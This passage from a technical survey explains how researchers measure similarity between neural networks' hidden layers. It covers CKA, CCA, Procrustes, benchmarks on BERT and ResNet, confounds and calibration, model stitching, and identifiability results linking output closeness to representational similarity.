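The amount of data and the noise in it matter too. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived a formula for a simple case. Two linear networks with one hidden layer each learn from their own n examples, with d numbers per input. A linear rule plus random noise generates the labels. Let S be the strength of the rule relative to the noise, and let α = n/d. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between what the two hidden layers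 learn is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1,

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

For S = 5, the correlation is 0.91 with three examples per input dimension (α = 3), 0.33 with 1.1 and 0.36 with 0.5. It falls to zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including its noise. The noise then dominates what each network learns, and the two datasets have different noise. With more data, the noise averages out.

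Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved in much the same way, although the similarity between their hidden layers did not fall to zero. Replacing some labels with random ones made the last hidden layers less alike, and they were least alike near the point where the networks could just fit the training set. Each pair of networks in this experiment started from the same weights but learned from different images, so the result reflects differences in training data rather than initialisation. Umar and Laio also found groups of networks that had equal error on new data but differed in how alike their hidden layers were. Similarity is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy in general, despite the correlation across widths.

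The training task also affects how similar networks' representations are. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap in training data and in tasks for image classifiers, image generators and small language models. More overlap of either kind generally went with greater similarity, and the effect was strongest when both increased.

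Networks with more tasks in common usually also see more of the same data, so the researchers created a dataset that separates the two. Each image has a shape and a digit in some colour, and every network sees the same images. In one condition, one network learns to name the shape and the other the digit. In the other condition, both networks learn all three attributes. The conditions also differ in difficulty, since the networks in the first have eight and ten classes and those in the second have 800. Some of the added similarity may therefore come from having to keep more information about each image, whatever the other network is learning.

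*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) also suggests that networks' hidden layers are more alike when the networks learn more tasks. Between networks that had each learned a single task, CKA in the fifth layer could be as low as 0.48. When each network learned two tasks, it was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations. The trend also held for networks that learned the same tasks from different initialisations. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only three initialisations, but the direction makes sense, since every additional task restricts what a hidden layer can discard.

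### Large language models

Training a large language model several times is expensive, so direct comparisons across initialisations are rare. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained language models from three seeds on 10 billion tokens each and computed CKA between all the layers within each model. The resulting patterns were very similar across the seeds, so if, say, layers 3 and 4 were alike in one model, they were usually alike in the others. The comparison did not test whether layer 3 of one model resembled layer 3 of another. The models took their Transformer blocks from an earlier stage of training, so they did not start from entirely random weights.

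Other studies compare public models from different developers, which differ in data and design as well as initialisation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) used a version of CKA corrected for small samples and found scores above 0.5 for every pair of unrelated models it tested. For untrained versions of the models, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46. Training therefore raised the similarity, but much of it was present before training. Some of this initial similarity probably comes from the input text, since even random weights give similar activations to similar inputs.

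*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower scores, between 0.16 and 0.42, for the middle layers of three such models. The untrained networks appeared more alike than the trained ones, which the paper attributes to a few units with very large activations that dominate CKA more after training. The two studies used different models and inputs, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they also disagree on whether training raises or lowers CKA between language models.

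## What a similarity score says about shared information

Two layers can hold the same information about a label and still get a low similarity score, or get a high score and differ in the direction that carries the label. Both happened with linear CKA in the four-image example with the patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃. A score is evidence of shared information only if it is related to what a decoder can recover or how the networks behave. Researchers have looked for that relationship by analyzing the measures mathematically and by testing them on networks with known differences.

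### Similarity as average agreement between decoders

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that CKA and CCA, which seem to compare geometry, also measure how closely linear decoders agree. Suppose a target z has one number per image, such as 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and one linear decoder predicts z from layer X while another predicts it from layer Y. Their agreement is the product of their two outputs for each image, summed over all images. This sum is large when both decoders give outputs far from zero with the same signs.

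For n images, the decoder on X uses the weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards outputs that follow the target. The second penalises large weights, large outputs or both, depending on the matrix G. The resulting outputs are Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ, and K_Y is the same matrix for Y. If we draw the targets at random, with values that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across images, the average agreement is

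E[(K_X z) · (K_Y z)] = tr(K_X K_Y).

Dividing this by the geometric mean of each layer's agreement with itself gives a score between 0 and 1. The choice of G determines which measure results:

| G | Type of decoder | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A constant times the identity | Penalises only large weights | Linear CKA |
| Covariance of the activations | Least squares | Mean squared canonical correlation, for layers of equal width |
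| Covariance plus a constant times the identity | Ridge regression | GULP, which averages the squared difference between the outputs |

This also shows why CKA favours high-variance directions. With CKA's penalty, the outputs are proportional to XXᵀz. If X has columns 10u₁ and u₂, the output for the target u₁ is 100 times as large as the output for u₂. With least squares, each output equals its target.

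Random targets differ from class labels in that two frogs share a class but have unrelated random target values. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the best linear decoder from Tiny-10's 64 pooled units would explain only about 0.64% of the variance of a random target on average. The class is a rare exception because training shaped the layer to predict it. The decoders' average agreement over random targets can therefore be high even if they disagree completely about the class.

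Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target z in advance when the question concerns a particular task. One can also look for the target on which the decoders agree least, where their agreement equals the smallest eigenvalue of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). The results cover regression from centred activations, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers to future work. Two decoders can give nearly the same outputs and both predict the label badly, so agreement does not measure accuracy.

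The orthogonal Procrustes distance is stricter than average agreement. Scale both layers to an overall size of 1, and let P be the Procrustes distance between them. Let D be the average squared difference between the outputs of the CKA-type decoders, and let R be roughly the number of dimensions over which K_X and K_Y differ. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the decoders nearly agree on average, but the reverse holds only when R is small. If D is 0.01, for example, P² is at most 0.14 when R is 2 but can be as large as 1 when R is 100.

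### Testing the measures on BERT

Ding and colleagues tested the measures. They argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. Most of their experiments used BERT, a Transformer that researchers often adapt to classify text.

In one test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, and trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using what remained. With nothing deleted, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the altered layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

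| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A layer that had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing was still as similar to the original, as measured by CKA, as the same layer from another training run would be. This is compatible with CKA matching the layers of Tiny-10 with 99.3% success, because a few high-variance directions can be enough to identify a layer's depth.

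PWCCA did best on deletion but was too sensitive to the random seed. It put the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, even though probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer of another model from the fourth or tenth layer of the same one, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

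To compare the measures more systematically, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference. They correlated every other representation's distance from the reference with the gap in accuracy between the two. The table gives Spearman rank correlations for the language models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
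| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

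Procrustes came first in only one row but second in all the others. The argument for it is this consistency, and the margins are small. It averaged 0.58 over the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

The fourth row suggests that a measure should not always ignore the seed. The accuracy of 100 fine-tuned models ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading sentence pairs, which share many words but do not follow from one another. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though they were computed on ordinary sentences, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds reflected real differences in behaviour. No measure did well in the last two rows. On image classifiers, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

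### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs (data about linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Five of its six tests use the last hidden layer. Two of the six check whether a measure follows differences in the networks' predictions. The other four use networks or layers that should differ by design, such as networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones.

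The table shows some of the scores for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on a hundred ImageNet classes. "Neighbours" is the nearest-neighbour overlap. The first two rows and the last give rank correlations. The other rows measure how well the scores separate pairs of networks trained the same way from pairs trained differently, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

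| Test | CKA, BERT | CKA, ResNet-18 | Neighbours, BERT | Neighbours, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| True or random training labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Amount of data augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
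| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

No similarity measure ranked first in all three areas tested. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which few studies use, ranked first for images. Procrustes ranked in the upper half in all three areas.

For ResNet-18, both measures in the table perfectly separated networks that had learned true labels from networks that had memorised random ones, but neither was good at predicting which of two ordinary training runs would be more accurate. The prediction tests are difficult partly because their networks differ only in their seeds, and partly because some differences in output may come from the final layer alone.

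Newer measures have raised some of these scores by using several layers at once. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn each layer's matrix of similarities between inputs into the transition probabilities of a random walk, where steps to more similar inputs are more likely. Multiplying the transition matrices of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer. They compare two networks' combined matrices using CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on distances.

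On BERT, the CKA version had a correlation of 0.43 with differences in accuracy, while the best of the 24 earlier measures had 0.35. On SmolLM2, a larger language model, the distance version reached 0.74 for differences in output, up from 0.57. The CKA version also raised the best correlation on the antonym test from 0.24 to 0.41. But for BERT's outputs both versions did worse than some older measures, and on ResNet-18 their correlation with accuracy was only half that of ordinary CKA. Khandaita and Gerken used widely spaced layers for the accuracy tests and the deepest layers for the output tests, so someone with a new question would not know in advance which layers to combine.

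### A few images can determine CKA

Moving a single image can make CKA treat two nearly identical layers as unrelated. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this by comparing a layer with a copy in which some images have moved a distance c in one direction. If only one image moves, then as c grows, linear CKA approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / mean of ‖xᵢ‖²) · √D.

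Here x is the image's original activations after centring, and D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the effective number of dimensions, where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. With 10,000 images, nine effective dimensions, and a moved image of average squared length, the limit is 3/9,999, or about 0.0003. The direction separating the moved image from all the others comes to hold nearly all the variance in the copy but holds very little in the original.

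Shifting a whole class's activations can also lower CKA without making the class harder to recognise. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and shifted one class's activations in a direction that did not cross a linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to about zero, although the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both.

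They also retrained a network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy started at 85.9% and was 85.4% both after they maximised CKA between the first and last layers and after they minimised it between all layers. They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword. In a network where they had maximised CKA between all layers, they found that part of one class had moved far away from the other images, although the training objective had not required this.

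Ordinary training does not aim for a particular CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that these problems may never arise in many applications. However, they cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between late layers of very large networks. A researcher who compares public models usually does not know whether something similar has happened in those models.

They advise using several measures, for example by adding Procrustes, and plotting the activations, but they do not offer a corrected CKA. The choice of added measures matters. In the example with one distant image among 10,000, the squared Procrustes distance would approach 1.98 out of 2, so Procrustes would fail as badly as CKA. Mean CCA for a layer of 64 units would stay above 0.98, because 63 of the 64 directions are unchanged, and the nearest-neighbour overlap would hardly change. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel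 was also robust to the shifts in an artificial test, but narrow kernels were worse at matching the layers of Tiny-10.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Even a network with random weights produces similar activations for similar inputs, so two networks can have a high CKA without having learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show this in the first layer of ResNet-18 in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one, using different numbers for each network. The CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

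Their correction removes the part of each layer's similarity matrix that the pixels can predict. Let K be the matrix of similarities between images in a layer and K₀ the same matrix for the raw pixels. They choose the number α that makes

K − αK₀

as small as possible, do the same for the other network, and compute CKA from what is left, after an adjustment that removes negative eigenvalues. With this correction the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The illustration used only 20 images, so the exact values mean little.

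A larger test paired an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the random networks were made. The corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than 4%, so the correction helps mainly in early layers, where pixels have the most influence.

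Whether to correct the score depends on the question. If two layers both preserve the brightness of every image, they share that information, and a probe could read it from either. The uncorrected score includes information that the networks merely pass on from the input, so the corrected score is a better guide to what they have learned in common.

### Chance similarity in wide layers

CKA also rises when layers have many units and researchers compare them on few inputs. Suppose two layers contain independent random numbers. With enough units, each input's dot product with itself is large compared with its dot products with the other inputs. XXᵀ and YYᵀ then both resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, and therefore each other. For n inputs and d units in each layer, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 units, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,024 texts, two such layers would score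 about 0.80. With Tiny-10's 64 pooled units and 10,000 images, they would score about 0.006. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance similarity is lower, but it still depends on width.

Unbiased estimators of CKA correct for this, mainly by leaving out the diagonal entries, in which each input is compared with itself. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a more general method that works with any measure. It shuffles the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one image line up with the other network's activations for a different image, and computes the score again. After 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is a value that unrelated layers would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

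max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. If τ is 0.80, a CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and anything up to 0.80 becomes zero. For CKA, the results closely match those of an unbiased estimator.

The same method corrects for searching through layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be high partly by luck. The correction applies each shuffle to all the layers of a model and records the highest score each time. Calibrating every pair separately and then taking the highest score does not correct for the search.

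These corrections changed the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Calibration changes overlap little because two unrelated layers share on average only k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the vision models in which inputs they placed close together, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry was converging.

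Calibrating a similarity score by shuffling does not remove the similarity that comes from the inputs. Shuffling breaks every link between the two networks, including the one created by giving them the same images, so two untrained networks can still score well above the threshold.

### The choice of inputs

All these repairs take the set of inputs as given. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that the choice of inputs can matter more than the measure. They studied how well 27 representations of speech reproduce the arrangement of vowels, using an independent standard that calculates each vowel's position from two resonances of the vocal tract. For each representation, they averaged the activations for every vowel and correlated the distances between these averages with the distances in the standard.

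One study measured how far trained speech models outperform simple, unlearned spectral features. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in the study's data, the difference was 0.0545. But if two analysts each picked five of those categories at random, their estimates of the difference would be 0.146 apart on average. The number of categories had no measurable effect. In Polish, discarding very short vowels changed the difference from −0.047 to −0.002.

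Replacing the distance correlation with CKA or Procrustes had less effect. All three measures ranked the 27 representations similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.94, though they agreed less about the trained models alone. Changing the vowels also affected the rankings less than the size of the differences. The rank correlation was 0.93 between two random sets of 14 vowels but only 0.54 between two sets of five.

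The large effect of choosing categories was found in a single language, and it applies to studies that average the inputs in each category. Comparisons of image classifiers usually give each image its own row, so the analyst chooses only which images to include, but few studies report how much their scores depend on that choice.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freeze both, and train a small layer s between them. The stitching penalty is the increase in A's error:

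penalty = min over s of L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A),

where L is the error on the task and ∘ means applying one part after another. In a convolutional network, s is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position in the same way but cannot move anything to another position. The researchers train s on the training images and measure the penalty on test images.

The penalty was at most about three percentage points at any layer for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations, and at most about five between an ImageNet network trained on labels and one trained without them. By contrast, CKA between networks from different initialisations varied with the architecture and the task, and was sometimes close to zero. Lower layers trained on more data could improve a weaker network, making the penalty negative. A symmetric measure could not show this, because it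 does not indicate which of two layers is better.

Part of the disagreement with CKA comes from activations that are irrelevant to the task. If we add 1,000 units of random noise to a layer, CKA falls, but s can give the new units zero weight. Conversely, shuffling the positions in every image's activations in the same way leaves CKA at 1, but it destroys the spatial pattern that A's upper layers use, and a 1 × 1 convolution cannot restore it. A high penalty may therefore mean only that s was too simple.

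A low penalty shows that B's lower layers hold enough information for the task, in a form that s can convert for A's upper layers. To check that s could not produce a low penalty by itself, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network. The penalty was high mostly at later layers, so a low penalty is weaker evidence that B has learned the same things as A when the networks are joined at an early layer.

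A join just before the final layer is also weak evidence, for a different reason. If s multiplies B's activations h by a matrix S and adds a vector t, the logits are

W(Sh + t) + b,

where W and b belong to A. When W has as many independent rows as there are classes, WS can equal any matrix of the right shape. The stitched network is then just a linear probe on B, and its accuracy does not depend on what A has learned.

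Between these extremes, A's frozen upper layers make the test more demanding, but s still learns from the labels and can use any signal that predicts them. Suppose A recognises water birds by their shape and B recognises them by the water behind them. If every water bird in the photographs is on water, s could turn B's response to water into the activations that A's upper layers need for "water bird". The penalty would be low even though the two networks relied on different information in the image. Testing the stitched network on photographs of water birds on land would reveal the difference.

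## Whether networks with similar outputs have similar hidden layers

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, but it requires training a new layer between them. Another approach is to work out what the networks' outputs imply about their hidden layers. Mathematicians have a fairly complete answer for the last hidden layer. It depends mainly on whether the networks have more classes than hidden units and on how one measures the closeness of their outputs.

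### Networks with identical probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map. They call this property linear identifiability. The result applies to any classifier that ends in a linear layer and a softmax, including language models such as GPT-2, and the earlier layers can have any architecture.

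The proof requires the differences between the rows of the final weights W to span all d dimensions of the last hidden layer, which is possible only with at least d + 1 classes. The activations h, taken over all inputs, must also span all d dimensions. Only one of the two networks has to meet these two conditions, but both must have the same width.

For example, suppose network A has two hidden units and three classes, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An input with activations (2, 1) then has logits 2, 1 and 3. In network B, the first hidden unit always equals the sum of A's two units, and the second equals A's second. The same input has activations (3, 1) in B. If B's rows are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), its logits are again 2, 1 and 3, and they equal A's on every input. According to the theorem, a network of the same width can match A's probabilities everywhere only if its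 activations are related to A's by a linear map like this one.

The proof starts from the same log ratios that make it possible to recover h from a network's probabilities. With class 0 as the reference, and without the constants b, which only add a fixed shift to the map, each ratio is

log(pᵢ / p₀) = (wᵢ − w₀) · h,

where wᵢ is the row of W for class i. If the two networks have the same probabilities, these ratios are also the same, so

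(wᵢ − w₀) · h = (wᵢ′ − w₀′) · h′.

Choose d classes for which the differences on the left are linearly independent, and stack the d equations. This gives Lh = L′h′, where L and L′ are square matrices that contain only weights. Since L is invertible,

h = L⁻¹L′h′.

The same matrix L⁻¹L′ works for every input. It must be invertible, because otherwise h would always stay within fewer than d dimensions.

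All the canonical correlations between the two layers are therefore 1, although linear CKA can still be well below 1.

### What remains free when there are fewer classes

The theorem does not apply to Tiny-10 because it has only ten classes, while its last hidden layer has 64 units. Identical probabilities fix at most nine dimensions of h, up to an invertible map, and leave at least 55 free.

If two such networks had identical log-probabilities on every image, and these varied in nine independent ways, nine of the canonical correlations between their hidden layers would be 1. Activations in the other 55 dimensions could be unrelated, with correlations of 0, which would make the mean 0.14. Training may make real networks more alike than this, but matching outputs do not guarantee it.

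### Nearly identical probabilities and unrelated hidden layers

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the inputs:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence from p to q is the extra log loss from predicting q when the true probabilities are p, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a very small KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not imply nearly matching hidden layers, even with more classes than hidden units.

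The proof uses two networks that arrange the classes differently. In network A, the rows of W all have length ρ but point in different directions, and the activations for each class cluster near that class's row. Network B has the same rows and clusters but assigns them to different classes, so different classes are neighbours. Each image's activations keep the same angle to the row of the image's own class, so both networks predict the same class.

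A small example shows the effect. Take two hidden units and five classes, spaced evenly around a circle:

| Class | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° |
| Dog | 72° | 144° |
| Horse | 144° | 288° |
| Truck | 216° | 72° |
| Ship | 288° | 216° |

Suppose each image's activations have length 1 and point along the row for its class. When ρ is 3, both networks give a photograph of a cat a 79% probability of being a cat. Network A gives "dog" 10% and "truck" 0.3%, while B swaps these two probabilities, and the KL divergence is 0.65. When ρ is 18, both networks give "cat" a probability above 99.999%, and the KL divergence is 0.00016. The activations are the same for both values of ρ, and those in A are uncorrelated with those in B, so mean CCA is zero in both cases.

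Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of networks of this kind and increased ρ step by step:

| Length of the rows, ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The training loss has the same weakness. If each training input has only one correct label, two networks can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero even though their hidden layers are far from linearly related.

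### Networks trained in the ordinary way

These networks are artificial, so the researchers also looked for rearranged classes in trained networks. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 several times, with a last hidden layer of only two units so that they could plot the activations. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, stayed neighbours across runs, but other neighbours changed. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was 0.55.

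The pair shows that equally good networks can arrange the classes differently. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, nearly as large as the loss, so the pair does not show that this happens when the outputs are close.

The narrow layer also makes rearrangement more likely. With two units, the classes lie in a plane, where each has only a few neighbours. With nine or more units, ten class means can all be equally far apart, as they are under neural collapse. Swapping classes then only rotates or reflects the arrangement, which leaves mean CCA at 1. Rearrangement should therefore matter most in networks with many more classes than hidden units, such as language models.

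Some experiments suggest that training brings last hidden layers closer together than the theory requires. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, using two units in the last hidden layer. Mean CCA rose during training and levelled off near its maximum after about 4,000 steps. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top half of an image with its bottom half. The learned representations became more alike with more training data and as the networks were widened from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

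In an SVCCA comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This would be expected if similar predictions constrain the last hidden layer most, but the theorem does not cover the comparison because the four models differ in width and in the probabilities they produce.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect of width in small networks trained on points in a plane. When they widened the earlier layers from 16 to 256 units but kept the last hidden layer at two, both the output distributions and the last hidden layers of separately trained networks became more alike. Averaging over more units could explain the effect in the earlier studies of width, but not here, because the layers they compared stayed equally narrow. However, they kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy,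 which excluded more of the narrow networks than the wide ones.

### Why logits reveal differences that KL divergence hides

Suppose two networks see the same photograph of a cat and give these probabilities:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| B | 0.998999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

For the cat, network A gives "dog" a higher probability than "truck", and network B does the opposite. The KL divergence is only 0.007, because it multiplies each log ratio by the probability of the class, and both of these classes are very unlikely. After centring, the logits for "dog" differ by 6.9, and so do those for "truck", so the sum of the squared differences is 95.

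The exact probabilities also contain this difference, but KL divergence gives it almost no weight. Rounding to two decimal places erases it, because all four small probabilities become zero.

The weighting also affects training. If B is a student learning from A, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to B's "dog" logit is B's probability for "dog" minus A's, about −0.001. The gradient of the squared logit difference is about −13.8, so training on it corrects B's ranking of unlikely classes much more strongly.

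### A guarantee based on logits

In their 2026 paper on logit distance, Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small enough logit distance does guarantee similar last hidden layers. Write δ² for the squared difference between two networks' centred logits, summed over the classes and averaged over the inputs. For two networks with d hidden units,

mean CCA ≥ 1 − δ² / (dμ_d).

Here μ_d is the dth largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first network's logits. It is the variance of the logits along the direction in which they vary least, among the d directions in which they vary. With 50 hidden units, μ_d = 0.5 and δ² = 2.5, the mean CCA is guaranteed to be at least 0.9.

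The proof starts by predicting one network's activations from the other's with a linear map. Any part of h that the map cannot predict also causes an error in the logits, and the average squared size of that error cannot exceed δ². This leads to a more detailed bound:

Σᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²) μᵢ ≤ δ².

The ρᵢ are the canonical correlations, and 1 − ρᵢ² is the share of variance that a linear prediction leaves unexplained in each canonical direction. If the logits vary widely in every direction, even a small mismatch in the hidden layers produces a large logit distance. Replacing each μᵢ with the smallest one gives the bound on mean CCA.

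In the example with five classes on a circle, δ² is 5ρ², so it grows from 45 to 1,620 as ρ goes from 3 to 18, even though the KL divergence almost vanishes. The eigenvalue μ_d grows at the same rate, and the bound on mean CCA stays at −1. This is too low to imply any similarity, which is correct because the two layers are unrelated. For the bound to be informative, the logit distance has to be small relative to the variation in the logits, not just in absolute terms.

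A similar result holds for individual attributes. Suppose a linear probe can predict the colour of a bird's crest from a teacher's last hidden layer. If W has full column rank, an equivalent probe exists on the teacher's logits. If a student's logits are close to the teacher's, that probe will give nearly the same predictions on them, and so will the equivalent probe on the student's h. Nielsen and colleagues use this argument to bound how much worse the attribute's prediction can become. The bound is proportional to δ² and also depends on the size of the probe's weights.

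### Why small KL divergence gives a weak guarantee

Logit distance and KL divergence are related. A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because δ² ≥ 2 KL. In the other direction, Nielsen and colleagues need an additional assumption, that neither network ever gives any class a probability below some number τ, where τ is less than 1/3. Then

δ² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) KL.

The factor in front of the KL divergence is large even for moderate values of τ. If the smallest probability is 0.001, then (log τ)² is 47.7, and the factor is 4 × 47.7 / 0.001, or about 191,000. In the example with 50 hidden units, guaranteeing a mean CCA of 0.9 would require a KL divergence of at most 0.000013.

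The factor is larger for language models, because the smallest of C probabilities cannot exceed 1/C and C is large. For gpt-oss, which has 201,088 tokens, the factor is at least 120 million, and it is that low only if the model gives every token the same probability.

A better proof could lower these numbers but not solve the problem. Suppose one network gives the rarer of two classes a probability of 0.002 and another gives it 0.001. The squared logit distance is then 0.24 and the KL divergence is 0.00039, a ratio of about 620. Nielsen and colleagues use such pairs to show that any valid bound must grow roughly in proportion to 1/τ.

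Networks with a small KL divergence may still often have similar hidden layers, despite the weak bound. Some studies have found linear similarity between the hidden layers of networks trained with ordinary log loss. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as the early phase of training, may be responsible for this similarity.

### Training students on probabilities or logits

Distillation is a practical test because it trains a student to match a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues compared three kinds of student. The first minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, the second minimised the absolute differences between the centred logits, and the third minimised the squared differences. They trained five teachers for each dataset and five students of each kind per teacher.

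All the networks had more classes than units in the last hidden layer, as the theory requires:

- The synthetic data consisted of points on spirals in a plane, with seven classes and two hidden units.
- For CIFAR-100, a 50-layer ResNet taught an 18-layer one, with 100 classes and 50 hidden units.
- SUB contains generated images of 33 bird species, each with one altered attribute, such as the colour of the crest. These networks had ten hidden units.

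The teachers for SUB learned both the species and the attributes, while the students learned only from the teachers' outputs for the species. The researchers then trained linear probes to identify which of the 33 attributes each image had. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Data | Network | Class accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Teacher | 99.9% | | |
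| | KL student | 99.9% | 0.58 | |
| | Absolute-logit student | 99.9% | 0.999 | |
| | Squared-logit student | 99.9% | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 54.0% | | |
| | KL student | 48.0% | 0.52 | |
| | Absolute-logit student | 49.2% | 0.77 | |
| | Squared-logit student | 49.3% | 0.76 | |
| SUB | Teacher | 91% | | 92% |
| | KL student | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| | Absolute-logit student | 92% | 0.99 | 75% |
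| | Squared-logit student | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

On SUB, the KL students identified the species slightly more accurately than their teachers but lost almost all linearly decodable information about the attributes. The students trained on logits kept most of that information, a difference that class accuracy would not have revealed.

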